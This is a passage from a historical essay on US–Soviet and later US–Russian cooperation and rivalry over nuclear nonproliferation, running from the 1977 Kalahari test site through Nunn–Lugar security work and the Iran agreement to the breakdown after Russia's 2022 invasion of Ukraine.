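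At a press conference on 23 August, Carter said South Africa had assured him that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would not test any. He also called for international safeguards on its nuclear plants, according to the *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The next day Prime Minister John Vorster complained in Cape Town that other countries had ignored his offer to share South Africa's enrichment process and now accused him of wanting to explode a bomb. The South African foreign ministry repeated in a cable to its embassies that "there will not be any nuclear explosive testing of any kind in South Africa", according to a summary in the same archive.

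### A test or a rehearsal

The pressure may have stopped a nuclear explosion. One American official said at the time that he was 99 per cent certain the construction was for an atomic test. Pabian (1995) also says the site was being prepared for an underground nuclear test, and thinks its discovery removed most doubts about South Africa's intentions.

South Africa probably could not have carried out a nuclear explosion that month. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' chronology, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, its scientists had built a full-scale device, but the pilot plant had not yet made enough highly enriched uranium for the core. They planned a "cold" test in August to check the device and the instruments, using a core of depleted uranium, which has the same mechanical and chemical properties but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. A real test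 was to follow in 1978. *Draft letter from H.M.S. Reid, 'South African Test Explosions'* (Reid 1977) shows that British diplomats had considered the possibility of non-nuclear explosions at the site by October 1977. Some eight months after the discovery, American analysts admitted in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to".

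If the later accounts are right, Brezhnev correctly identified the site's purpose but was wrong that South Africa was about to test a weapon. South Africa's assurances were false either way, because its government was developing a nuclear explosive. In October Vorster wrote to Carter denying that South Africa had any nuclear programme (*Letter from South African Prime Minister Vorster to US President Carter*, 1977).

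The pressure stopped the test but not the weapons programme. South Africa abandoned the site, and Farley's conditions went unmet. No inspectors came, the enrichment plant stayed closed to the IAEA, and the government did not join the treaty until 1991. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six weapons in the 1980s and started a seventh before dismantling them. They used the simple Hiroshima-type design, which does not strictly need a test. In 1977, as Richelson notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, American analysts judged that a South African bomb could be delayed but not prevented.

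The circumstances were also unusually favourable, as Bidgood and Potter acknowledge in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*. Moscow had no friendly relations with Pretoria to lose, though it risked exposing its spy. Carter risked more, because he needed South Africa's help in ending white rule in Rhodesia. His successor, Ronald Reagan, was more accommodating towards South Africa. According to the Wilson Center's *Advance Warning*, an American official told the South Africans early in Reagan's presidency that the administration wanted to restore America's reliability as a nuclear supplier. The official also discussed having France provide, with American support, the first fuel for their power station.

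### Consultations after Afghanistan

Christopher's complaint about publicity shows that by 1977 the two governments already had a habit of raising proliferation worries privately. They had discussed safeguards through their missions to the IAEA since at least 1974. In the late 1970s they also negotiated a joint draft treaty against radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The draft began as an American attempt to narrow a Soviet proposal to ban all new weapons of mass destruction, which US officials feared would cover "virtually anything". It never became a treaty, but specialists from both countries worked on it together for two years and often defended it together against other delegations at the disarmament conference in Geneva.

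After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter cut grain sales, boycotted the Moscow Olympics and asked the Senate to put off considering the second strategic arms treaty. But the two governments kept talking about proliferation, and from December 1982 they met roughly every six months. Richard Kennedy, Reagan's ambassador for non-proliferation, led the American side, and Andranik Petrosyants, the head of the Soviet atomic energy committee, led the Soviet side. They discussed countries of concern and export controls, and prepared for meetings of the IAEA and for the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

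The meetings continued through the worst period of US–Soviet relations in the 1980s. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and in November Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe. Anatoly Torkunov, then a first secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, recalls in a preface to the collection by Orlov and Semenov that scholars and congressional aides he knew kept their office doors open when he visited, so that their secretaries could see and hear them. When Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they issued a joint statement in which they called the proliferation consultations "businesslike and constructive" and promised to continue them.

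The consultations probably lasted partly because they mattered less to the leaders than the main disputes. Kolbin notes that non-proliferation was not a central topic between the two governments in these years, and that when Vance listed American concerns about Soviet behaviour in 1978, he named the military build-up, Africa and human rights. Specialists could meet without deciding anything that required a summit or an ally's consent. Potter and Bidgood give more weight to friendships like the one between Timerbaev and Bunn. Kolbin thinks personalities mattered little on the Soviet side before 1985, because five institutions, including the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the KGB, made policy together. Both may be right, since a committee can set policy and still rely on individuals to make the meetings useful.

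### Keeping allies and clients in line

Each power enforced the rules mostly within its own alliance, where it had the most influence. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there in 1971. His government ordered a French reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium. In 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned the government that its whole relationship with the United States, including military protection, was at stake. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and cancelled the plant in January 1976, though some weapons research continued for a while.

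The United States had to intervene more than once to stop Taiwan from pursuing nuclear weapons. Taiwan had begun looking into them after China's 1964 test and had a Canadian research reactor similar to the one India used. In September 1976, under American pressure, it promised to give up reprocessing. American inspectors found reasons to doubt the promise, and in 1977 Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor down for a time and dismantle some of its laboratories. The work later resumed. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. American officials then had the reactor shut permanently. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it depended on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel. Without Chang, though, the Americans might have learned of the work much later.

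The Soviet Union's most visible success was North Korea, which joined the treaty on 12 December 1985. Kolbin reports a belief that Moscow pressed North Korea to join at Washington's urging. In return for North Korea joining, Moscow agreed to supply it with a power reactor under safeguards. Soviet officials in Washington took credit for North Korea's decision and asked the Americans to make similar progress with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan.

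The CIA thought the Soviets also wanted to gain influence in North Korea at China's expense. It expected Moscow to supply fuel for the promised reactor and take back the spent fuel, as the Soviets usually did. It judged that such controls might restrain a weapons programme more effectively than treaty membership. But the controls would have covered only what Moscow supplied, and the Soviets never delivered the reactor. North Korea was finishing its own reactor at Yongbyon, which ran on domestic natural uranium, and went on to make plutonium there. It did not accept a safeguards agreement until 1992, years after the treaty's deadline.

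### Israel, Pakistan and India

The superpowers made exceptions to nonproliferation rules when enforcing them would have damaged a relationship they valued more. The United States had more of these relationships. A 1982 American intelligence estimate, quoted in Kolbin's chapter, said that proliferation caused difficulties between the United States and nearly every country the estimate discussed, and that the Soviet Union could be expected to take advantage.

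Israel was the oldest exception. It had built a reactor and an underground reprocessing plant at Dimona with French help, and American scientists had visited the site several times in the 1960s without finding the reprocessing plant. In September 1969 Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir privately. No full record of their conversation is public, but historians have inferred from later documents that the two leaders reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a nuclear weapon, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty. The American visits to Dimona also ended.

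Carter, who took proliferation more seriously than Nixon had, largely kept to this policy. In 1977 his government worried that Israel was working with South Africa on nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Menachem Begin denied it but avoided questions about other kinds of nuclear cooperation, according to the National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016). Carter decided that "we shouldn't push [the issue] any more for now". On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. Such a flash is the typical sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear test, but many intelligence analysts and weapons scientists disagreed, and suspicion fell mainly on Israel. Carter had good reason not to want a definite answer, because he was trying to preserve the peace treaty Israel and Egypt had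 signed that March.

The war in Afghanistan led the United States to reverse a nonproliferation policy it was already enforcing against Pakistan. Pakistan had begun working toward a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India, and by the late 1970s it was secretly building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. In April 1979 Carter cut off most aid, as American law required. On 26 December, as Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to him that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy".

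Pakistan was the main route for supplying the Afghan resistance, and Reagan gave it a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion. In 1985 Congress made further aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so, while American intelligence agencies watched Pakistan acquire nearly everything it needed to build one. Bush declined to certify in October 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. American officials had kept raising the nuclear program with Pakistan, and aid may have given them some influence over whether it tested a device. But the timing makes it hard to believe that the presidents based their decisions on the evidence alone.

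The Soviet Union had made its own exception for India. The two countries had signed a friendship treaty in 1971, and the Soviet Union wanted India as a partner against China. For years Soviet officials had maintained that a peaceful nuclear explosive was no different from a bomb, so they could not defend India's 1974 test of one without contradicting themselves. They also could not condemn it without offending a friend, so they said nothing, which India appreciated. When Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, the Soviet Union sold India heavy water for its power reactors. It required IAEA safeguards for the sale, but India's other plants remained closed to inspectors.

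Washington also made an exception for India. In 1980 Carter approved a shipment of uranium fuel for the American-built reactors at Tarapur, although India refused full-scope safeguards and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had unanimously opposed the export. He did not want to push India closer to Moscow after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment, but the Senate let it through by two votes.

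Kolbin draws on telegrams in which Hungarian diplomats in New Delhi reported on Soviet thinking in the 1980s. In 1986 Soviet officials thought India would almost inevitably get nuclear weapons. They expected that Pakistan, Israel and South Africa would then arm openly, that local nuclear wars would become more likely, and that the West would blame Moscow. Yet a 1987 telegram describes the view that an Indian arsenal would strengthen the Soviet position. Kolbin calls this an illusion of "controlled proliferation", and the telegrams suggest it came from confidence in Moscow's hold over India. A Hungarian diplomat had reported in 1984 that some Soviet officials behaved as if Moscow had India "fully in its pocket".

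In January 1988 the Soviet Union leased India a nuclear-powered submarine, and that November it agreed to build two large power reactors at Kudankulam. The reactors would be under safeguards, but Moscow did not require India to open its other plants to inspection, even though it had wanted the London suppliers to adopt that condition a decade earlier.

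## Nuclear terrorism and unsecured material, 1980–2013

The threats and inducements that work on governments have much less effect on terrorist groups. American officials could make South Korea and Taiwan give up their weapons programmes because both governments relied on the United States for protection. A terrorist group has no such protector to lose and no cities that a nuclear state could threaten to strike in retaliation, and some of its members may be willing to die.

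A terrorist group can't make fissile material, so it would have to steal or buy what a state had produced. Building a bomb from it would still be difficult, but Bunn, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2013), in the joint American and Russian report *Steps to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism*, judge that a technically sophisticated group might be able to build a crude one. Thieves would probably struggle to set off a stolen warhead that had modern electronic locks, but they could cut it open and use the material inside. The amount needed for a bomb is small and hard to detect, so police would have little chance of finding it once it had left the site, which makes guarding the store a much better defence than searching for stolen material.

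A plant that regularly weighs and records its nuclear material can notice a theft early. When police seize material, laboratories can measure its isotopes and impurities and sometimes work out which plant made it. The government responsible then knows where to fix its security, and any state tempted to give material to terrorists knows that others might trace it. But comparing samples requires governments to share information they usually keep secret.

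### What the two rivals agreed in the 1980s

The NPT does not require anyone to guard nuclear material against thieves. The first treaty to do so was the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in March 1980. It applies to civilian material and sets standards for protecting it during international transport, with stricter standards for more dangerous material. Anyone shipping at least two kilograms of plutonium, or five of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, must provide escorts who watch the shipment constantly and stay in close touch with a response force. Parties may not export or import nuclear material without an assurance that it will have the required protection. They must also make nuclear theft a serious crime, prosecute or extradite suspects on their territory, and help each other recover stolen material.

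Both superpowers signed the convention in 1980 and had ratified it by 1983, when they agreed on little else. It entered into force in February 1987. Its main gap was that the protection standards did not cover material that stayed inside a country, so a government could leave its own weapon-grade uranium poorly guarded without violating them.

In May 1983 President Reagan accepted a Pentagon proposal that the world's governments agree to consult each other if a nuclear incident involved terrorists. No worldwide agreement followed, but the United States and the Soviet Union reached a common understanding on such incidents in 1985. It supplements their 1971 accidents agreement, which required each side to notify the other at once of any unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war (U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce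 the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*). The 1971 agreement arguably already covered a terrorist bomb.

The two delegations signed the understanding during the spring session of the Standing Consultative Commission, the body in Geneva that oversaw the missile treaties. Washington announced it on 14 June, together with an understanding on missile defence dated 6 June (Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985)). An American official told reporters that the two texts "break no new ground", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. That seems fair, since the understanding could keep one superpower from mistaking a terrorist explosion for an attack by the other but did nothing to prevent such an explosion.

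In November 1983 a working group set up by two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed a nuclear risk reduction centre in each capital, open day and night. Its members included James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, and William Perry, a future one. Each centre would at first host a liaison officer from the other side, and the two governments might eventually staff the centres jointly. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) lists five possible functions. Three concerned third parties: planning for the use of nuclear weapons by a third party, keeping in close contact during a nuclear threat or incident caused by one, and exchanging information about events that might help a subnational group to acquire nuclear weapons or material. The other two were to explain military activities that the rival might misread and to discuss nuclear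 doctrine and forces.

The Pentagon disliked the plan. It thought the Soviets might use the centres for espionage and disinformation, and that they would become a "cumbersome, extra layer" in a crisis, when speed mattered most. It also worried that a permanent channel would give Moscow a claim to discuss every crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would only make worse. The State Department preferred to wait until the two sides had explored Reagan's more modest proposals.

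Reagan and Gorbachev discussed the idea of nuclear risk reduction centres at their Geneva summit in November 1985, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement on 15 September 1987. The centres opened in April 1988, connected by a satellite fax link. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, as published by the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, required no messages except notices of ballistic missile launches. According to the bureau's commentary, the centres were not meant to manage crises. Each government staffed its own centre, and the two governments did not exchange liaison officers.

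The agreement included none of the three functions that dealt with third parties. Either side could send other messages as a gesture of good will, including a warning about stolen plutonium, but neither had to. The two governments later used the centres to send inspection notices and data under their arms control treaties.

Official talks on terrorism in general started only at the end of the 1980s. Moscow proposed them in January 1989, and two months later James Baker, the American secretary of state, told the Soviet foreign minister that Washington was ready (Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Meet, Weigh Joint Anti-Terror Action*, 1989). That September a joint task force recommended sharing information on terrorist groups and their plans, and keeping terrorists from obtaining chemical or nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Soviets Seek Joint War on Terrorism*).

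In all these arrangements the two governments accepted the same duties, and neither paid the other or sent people into its nuclear stores. The relationship was quite different after 1991. Orlov and Semenov, the editors of the Russian collection, call the years up to 1991 "superpower cooperation" and the following decade the "rise and fall of U.S. patronage".

### Padlocks, wax seals and unpaid guards

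The Soviet system for protecting nuclear material had relied on closed borders, well-paid workers and the KGB. In a chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021), Matthew Bunn, who worked on the problem in President Bill Clinton's White House, describes what remained after the Soviet Union collapsed. Some fences had large holes, and a bolt cutter could open the padlocks on some storerooms. Anyone could fake the wax seals that were meant to reveal tampering. Workers sometimes went months without pay, and many sites had no detector to catch a worker carrying bomb material out in a briefcase. Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, behind a fence that had almost disappeared under weeds.

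In 1992 a worker at the Luch plant near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, a little at a time over several months. The plant's accountants wrote off a small percentage of uranium as unavoidable processing loss, and he took less than that, so they did not notice the theft. The police caught him by chance. Thieves took uranium from at least two naval sites in 1993. In 1994 the German police seized plutonium from a passenger arriving in Munich from Moscow, and the Czech police found nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague.

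None of these amounts was enough for a simple uranium bomb, which needs tens of kilograms. German intelligence agents posing as buyers also helped bring about the Munich case, so it is poor evidence of a real market. But the seizures include only what the police found, and the Luch theft shows how a plant could lose material without noticing.

American politicians were at first more worried about complete weapons. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Nunn and another senator, Richard Lugar, proposed using American defence money to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed their bill on 12 December. At first Congress provided no new money but allowed the Defense Department to take up to $400 million from its other programmes, which gave officials there a reason to be slow. The law also favoured American suppliers and required the administration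 to certify a long list of conditions.

The most urgent task was to prevent the Soviet Union's collapse from leaving four nuclear states. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had more than 3,000 strategic warheads on their territory, though Moscow still held the launch codes. All three governments agreed to give up the warheads and join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, and the last warhead left Belarus for Russia in November 1996. The Nunn–Lugar programme helped pay for moving the warheads and destroying the missile silos. Ukraine also received reactor fuel and written security assurances. By 2013, according to the Defense Department, the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. Arms control treaties would have required Russia to retire some of these anyway, but it might not have been able to afford it on time.

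### From one building to the navy

The work on unsecured nuclear material began badly. Soviet security managers had spent their careers keeping American spies out, and many doubted that letting Americans in would make their plants safer. In 1993 the US and Russian governments agreed to demonstrate modern security equipment at two sites that held only low-enriched uranium, which is useless for a bomb. Russian experts were then supposed to apply what they learned at more sensitive sites over several years. In January 1994 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called the state of Russian nuclear material a "clear and present danger", and the plan was plainly too slow.

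Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, suggested letting American and Russian laboratories arrange the work directly. The laboratories already had joint scientific projects, and some of their leaders knew each other. Under his plan, the Americans would buy Russian equipment where it was suitable and be more flexible about which buildings they had to see. Charles Curtis, a senior official at the US Energy Department, approved the plan and went to Congress himself to explain why preventing nuclear terrorism mattered more than tracking every dollar. By December 1994, Building 116 had a working security system to show visitors.

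Spending on this programme grew from $2 million in the 1994 fiscal year to more than $100 million in 1997. Its largest success came from a Russian initiative. The Kurchatov Institute, which had long designed reactors for the Russian navy, invited naval officers to see Building 116. The navy's commander then suggested that the institute improve security at naval sites, possibly with American help. Work began in 1996 at a store near Severomorsk, in the Arctic, and eventually reached every naval site with highly enriched uranium. Meanwhile, the navy moved the material into fewer places. The American money went through the institute's accounts, so people with Russian security clearances had their own reasons to push the project through their bureaucracy.

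Matthew Bunn thinks the experts on the two sides worked as equals, and the naval project supports his view. The governments were less equal, because the United States was paying. But the help was needed. In 1996 the director of central intelligence, John Deutch, told the Senate that not one nuclear facility in the former Soviet Union had adequate safeguards and security. As late as January 2001, a panel under Howard Baker and Lloyd Cutler called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material the most urgent unmet threat to American security. Kraska quotes this finding in *Averting Nuclear Terrorism*.

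### Moving uranium and buying it

The most thorough way to protect poorly guarded material is to remove it. In 1993 Kazakh officials told American diplomats about some 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, left over from a Soviet submarine fuel programme. An American engineer who visited early the next year found that it was weapon-grade and enough for perhaps two dozen bombs. Kazakhstan could not use the uranium or guard it properly, and American officials had heard that Iran was interested in the plant.

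The United States first asked Russia whether it wanted the uranium back, and Russia agreed to let the Americans have it. In October 1994 a team of about 30 Americans arrived at Ulba. They spent six weeks measuring and repacking the material, and in November military transport aircraft flew it to the United States. Kazakhstan received money and aid worth about $25 million. Russia did little more than consent, but the removal would have been much harder if Russian officials had objected to the United States collecting Soviet military fuel, as they easily could have.

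Later removals sent uranium to Russia. In August 2002 Russian and American officials took 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium there from a research institute at Vinča, near Belgrade. In return, the Serbs wanted help with their nuclear waste. American law did not allow the government to pay for this, so a private foundation provided $5 million. A 2004 agreement made such work routine. The two governments helped other countries convert their Soviet-designed research reactors to low-enriched fuel, and Russia took back the uranium it had supplied. This work reversed some of the effects of both governments' civilian nuclear programmes of the 1950s and 1960s.

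A much larger deal covered uranium from Russia's own warheads. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in a newspaper article that the United States buy this uranium for reactor fuel. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993 covering 500 tonnes over twenty years, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants turned the metal into a gas and mixed it with slightly enriched uranium until the share of uranium-235 fell from about 90 per cent to 4–5 per cent. One tonne of weapons uranium made about 29 tonnes of fuel. Turning the fuel back into bomb material would have required an enrichment plant.

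Disputes over money nearly ended the arrangement more than once. The American buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation, became a private company in 1998 and had a strong incentive to bargain for a lower price. The two sides also disagreed over payment for the natural uranium in the fuel, which was separate from payment for enriching it, and Russia held up deliveries. Congress spent $325 million to settle part of that dispute. Russia earned about $17 billion in total, and for much of the period fuel from its old warheads generated about a tenth of American electricity. The last shipment left St Petersburg in November 2013.

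Unlike the aid programmes, the sale involved Russia supplying something valuable, and each side's monitors visited the other's plants to check that the material went where it should. This may be why the deal survived when Russians were growing tired of receiving aid. Russia still had several hundred tonnes of weapons uranium in 2013, so the problem of theft remained. But the sale was a large part of the joint programmes that, according to a 2002 White House fact sheet published by the Acronym Institute, would eventually eliminate enough material for almost 25,000 weapons.

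### Making the treaty permanent, 1995

Russia wanted the NPT to last, with or without American money. The decision on extending the treaty was due in 1995. It was awkward for the nuclear states because many non-aligned governments wanted fixed periods with regular votes, to keep up the pressure for disarmament.

Selezneva recounts in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* that American, Russian and British diplomats began preparing together for the NPT extension conference in 1991. French diplomats joined them later, while China stayed away. The Americans and Russians wanted the same result but disagreed about how to get it. Russia expected an easy victory and proposed voting on the first day, before the conference reviewed how well the parties had kept their promises. The Americans were less confident. In the autumn of 1994 they counted only 50 to 60 certain supporters of the about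 86 they would need. They also thought a narrow majority would weaken the treaty, so they wanted to delay the vote until they had persuaded more governments.

In December 1994 Russia suggested that the nuclear states submit a short resolution without a preamble, to leave less to argue about. Washington feared that the non-aligned countries would respond with their own resolution and get it to a vote first. Moscow thought those countries were too divided to do so. Russia eventually accepted Canada's slower approach of winning over doubtful states one at a time. Thomas Graham, the chief American negotiator, visited more than 50 countries, and American and Russian officials met often to count votes and look for more.

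The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995. South Africa, which had given up its own bombs and had at first considered extending the treaty for a series of renewable periods, helped arrange a compromise. The treaty would continue indefinitely, and in return the nuclear states accepted a stronger review process and goals that included a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Egypt and other Arab states would not agree unless the conference also dealt with Israel, so the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It urged every state in the region to join the NPT but did not name Israel. On 11 May the conference adopted the package without a vote.

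This resembled the diplomacy of 1968 more than the aid programmes. Both governments were defending a privilege they shared, and each had influence that the other lacked, though the Americans did most of the lobbying. The two still disagreed about individual countries. On 10 May, the day before the decision, Clinton was in Moscow persuading President Boris Yeltsin to drop a proposed sale of enrichment equipment to Iran.

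### Rules for every country

After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, governments found it easier to imagine that terrorists would use a nuclear bomb if they had one. Bunn and colleagues report that al-Qaeda had tried repeatedly to buy nuclear material and recruit experts, but found no clear evidence that it succeeded. Russia had its own reasons to worry, because militants from the North Caucasus had scouted its warhead stores and once planned to seize a nuclear submarine.

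In 2002 the Group of Eight, which included Russia, promised to spend $20 billion over ten years on securing or destroying weapons of mass destruction, mainly in the former Soviet Union. In Bratislava in February 2005, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed to finish the planned security upgrades at Russian nuclear sites by the end of 2008. They set deadlines and named officials responsible for meeting them. By 2013 the upgrades were virtually complete, though Bunn and colleagues warned that Russia would have to maintain them and that guards and managers would have to keep taking security seriously.

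The two governments also tried to bind countries outside their bilateral programmes. Early in 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan admitted that he had sold nuclear technology abroad, through a network of private companies that export controls had largely missed. On 28 April the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which the United States had first negotiated with Russia and the other permanent members. It forbids all UN members to help non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires them to account for the relevant materials, guard them, police their borders and control exports, with penalties for violators.

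The resolution applies even to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT. Some governments complained that the Security Council was making law for countries that had no say in it. The resolution requires countries to adopt "appropriate effective" protection but doesn't specify how many guards or what kind of fence that means. A committee collects countries' reports and can help them find assistance.

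In 2005 the parties to the 1980 convention agreed to extend it to material in domestic use and storage, which would close its largest gap for civilian plants. By 2013, 97 countries had ratified the amendment, still too few to bring it into force. The UN also adopted a Russian proposal for a treaty on prosecuting nuclear terrorists.

Bush and Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in July 2006, with their two countries as co-chairs. Members hold joint exercises and endorse a set of principles, such as keeping good accounts of nuclear material, protecting civilian plants and sharing information about plots. Membership is voluntary and a government that ignores the principles faces no penalty, which probably helps explain why more than 80 countries joined within seven years. The two powers were formal equals again, but they committed themselves to little. Bunn and colleagues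 complain that neither government promised to improve security in its own country at the 2012 nuclear security summit in Seoul.

### Access and liability

The most persistent dispute in the Nunn–Lugar work was over access to Russian sites. The National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities* explains that American law could require American officials to visit a site and confirm that Russia was using American equipment as agreed, while Russian law might forbid them to enter. Both demands were reasonable, since Congress wanted to know where the money went and the sites held some of Russia's most sensitive secrets.

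The negotiators found partial solutions in detailed agreements that gave the Americans only enough access to check the work. The two sides also exchanged visits. In the summer of 1994 a Russian deputy minister inspected the plutonium stores at Hanford, in Washington state, and an American team then visited the plutonium building at Mayak, in the Urals. Russian experts eventually saw nearly all the main sites of the American weapons complex. But Russia never fully satisfied the Americans at Mayak, where the United States spent more than $300 million on a storage building for material from dismantled weapons. Russia would not allow the measurements that American officials wanted as proof that the plutonium going into the building had come from warheads.

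Disputes over liability also caused long delays. Under the 1992 umbrella agreement that governed Nunn–Lugar aid, Russia had to protect the United States and its contractors from almost any claim for damage. American officials argued that companies would not work in old nuclear plants without such protection. Russian officials objected that this rule could make Russia pay even if an American contractor caused damage on purpose. In 2003 the United States let two smaller nuclear agreements with Russia lapse because they lacked the same protection. The dispute also delayed a plan for each country to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium until the two governments reached a compromise in September 2006.

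Russians who had not taken part in the work tended to remember it as an intrusion. In Matthew Bunn's account, the Americans had more say because they were paying, and the programmes made Russia look too weak to look after its own weapons. By the late 2000s Russia had more money, its security services had more influence, and the most urgent repairs were finished. The umbrella agreement expired in June 2013. Its replacement allowed less work inside Russia, though the two governments could still help third countries protect their material. Most of the remaining work in Russia ended in 2014.

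## Breakdown and what survived, 2014–2026

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. Twenty years earlier, when Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain had promised in writing to respect its borders. Any government thinking of giving up a weapons programme could now see that the promise had not protected Ukraine.

The quarrel soon disrupted joint work on nuclear security. The other members of the Group of Eight stopped meeting with Russia, and Washington suspended some scientific exchanges. In December Russian officials told the Americans that they would accept no more help at most nuclear sites. Congress barred new contracts in Russia unless the energy secretary made an exception. Russia could by then afford its own fences and guards, so the main loss was that American experts could no longer check whether the equipment their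 country had paid for still worked.

Some cooperation outside Russia continued. The United States and Russia kept returning Soviet-supplied weapon-usable uranium to Russia from research reactors in other countries, including Uzbekistan in 2015 and Poland in 2016. The United States and China returned Chinese-supplied uranium to China from Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018. But in October 2016 President Putin suspended the agreement under which each side was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. He objected to the American disposal method on technical grounds, but he also made demands unrelated to plutonium, including an end to sanctions and fewer American troops in the newer NATO countries.

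### Keeping Iran separate from Ukraine

Iran had joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state but built an enrichment plant that it did not declare until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. When Russia took Crimea, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran over limits on its nuclear programme. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian negotiator, hinted that Moscow might change its position in the talks in response to Western sanctions, but it never did.

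The July 2015 agreement barred Iran for fifteen years from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent or stockpiling more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. IAEA inspectors could track the uranium from the mine onward. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

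Russia took about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium out of Iran that December. It also accepted an unusual procedure for restoring UN sanctions, under which it could not use its veto to protect Iran. If any party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that had complained could veto that vote. In 1946, Gromyko had refused to give up the veto over punishments.

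President Barack Obama said afterwards that there would have been no agreement without Russian help, and that he was surprised by how far Putin had kept the Iran talks separate from the conflict over Ukraine. Moscow had good reasons to help, since it wanted neither an Iranian bomb nor an American war near its southern border. But helping also meant letting a rival oil exporter back into the market when prices were low.

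President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A year later, Iran began to exceed them.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the five nuclear states that the NPT recognises issued a joint statement that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. According to Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, they also declared that the further spread of nuclear weapons had to be prevented, and reaffirmed their duty to negotiate under Article VI.

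In March negotiators in Vienna were close to restoring the Iran agreement when Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, demanded a written American guarantee that the new sanctions would not affect Russian trade with Iran. In 2014 Ryabkov had only hinted at linking sanctions to the Iran talks. Russia soon relented, but the talks had lost momentum, other disputes were still open, and the parties never restored the agreement.

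The NPT review conference met that August. Russian troops had occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March, and Russia would not accept a final document that referred to the occupation. Russia alone blocked the text, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary body of 89 states that Washington and Moscow chaired together, stopped holding official meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and appears not to have resumed them. No state had to withdraw for the meetings to stop.

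Policy on North Korea changed more sharply. In 2017 the United States, Russia and China voted for several rounds of UN sanctions on its nuclear and missile programmes. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed a new round, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing sanctions. By then Russia was firing North Korean shells and Iranian-designed drones at Ukraine, and North Korean soldiers later joined the fighting on its side. Washington had also put a wartime partner ahead of nonproliferation, with Pakistan in the 1980s, but Russia went further by ending the panel's monitoring.

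Putin also announced in 2023 that he was stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus and training Belarusian crews to deliver them. Soviet diplomats had spent much of 1965 and 1966 trying to ban the same arrangement in NATO, and Putin cited NATO's practice as his justification.

### February 2026

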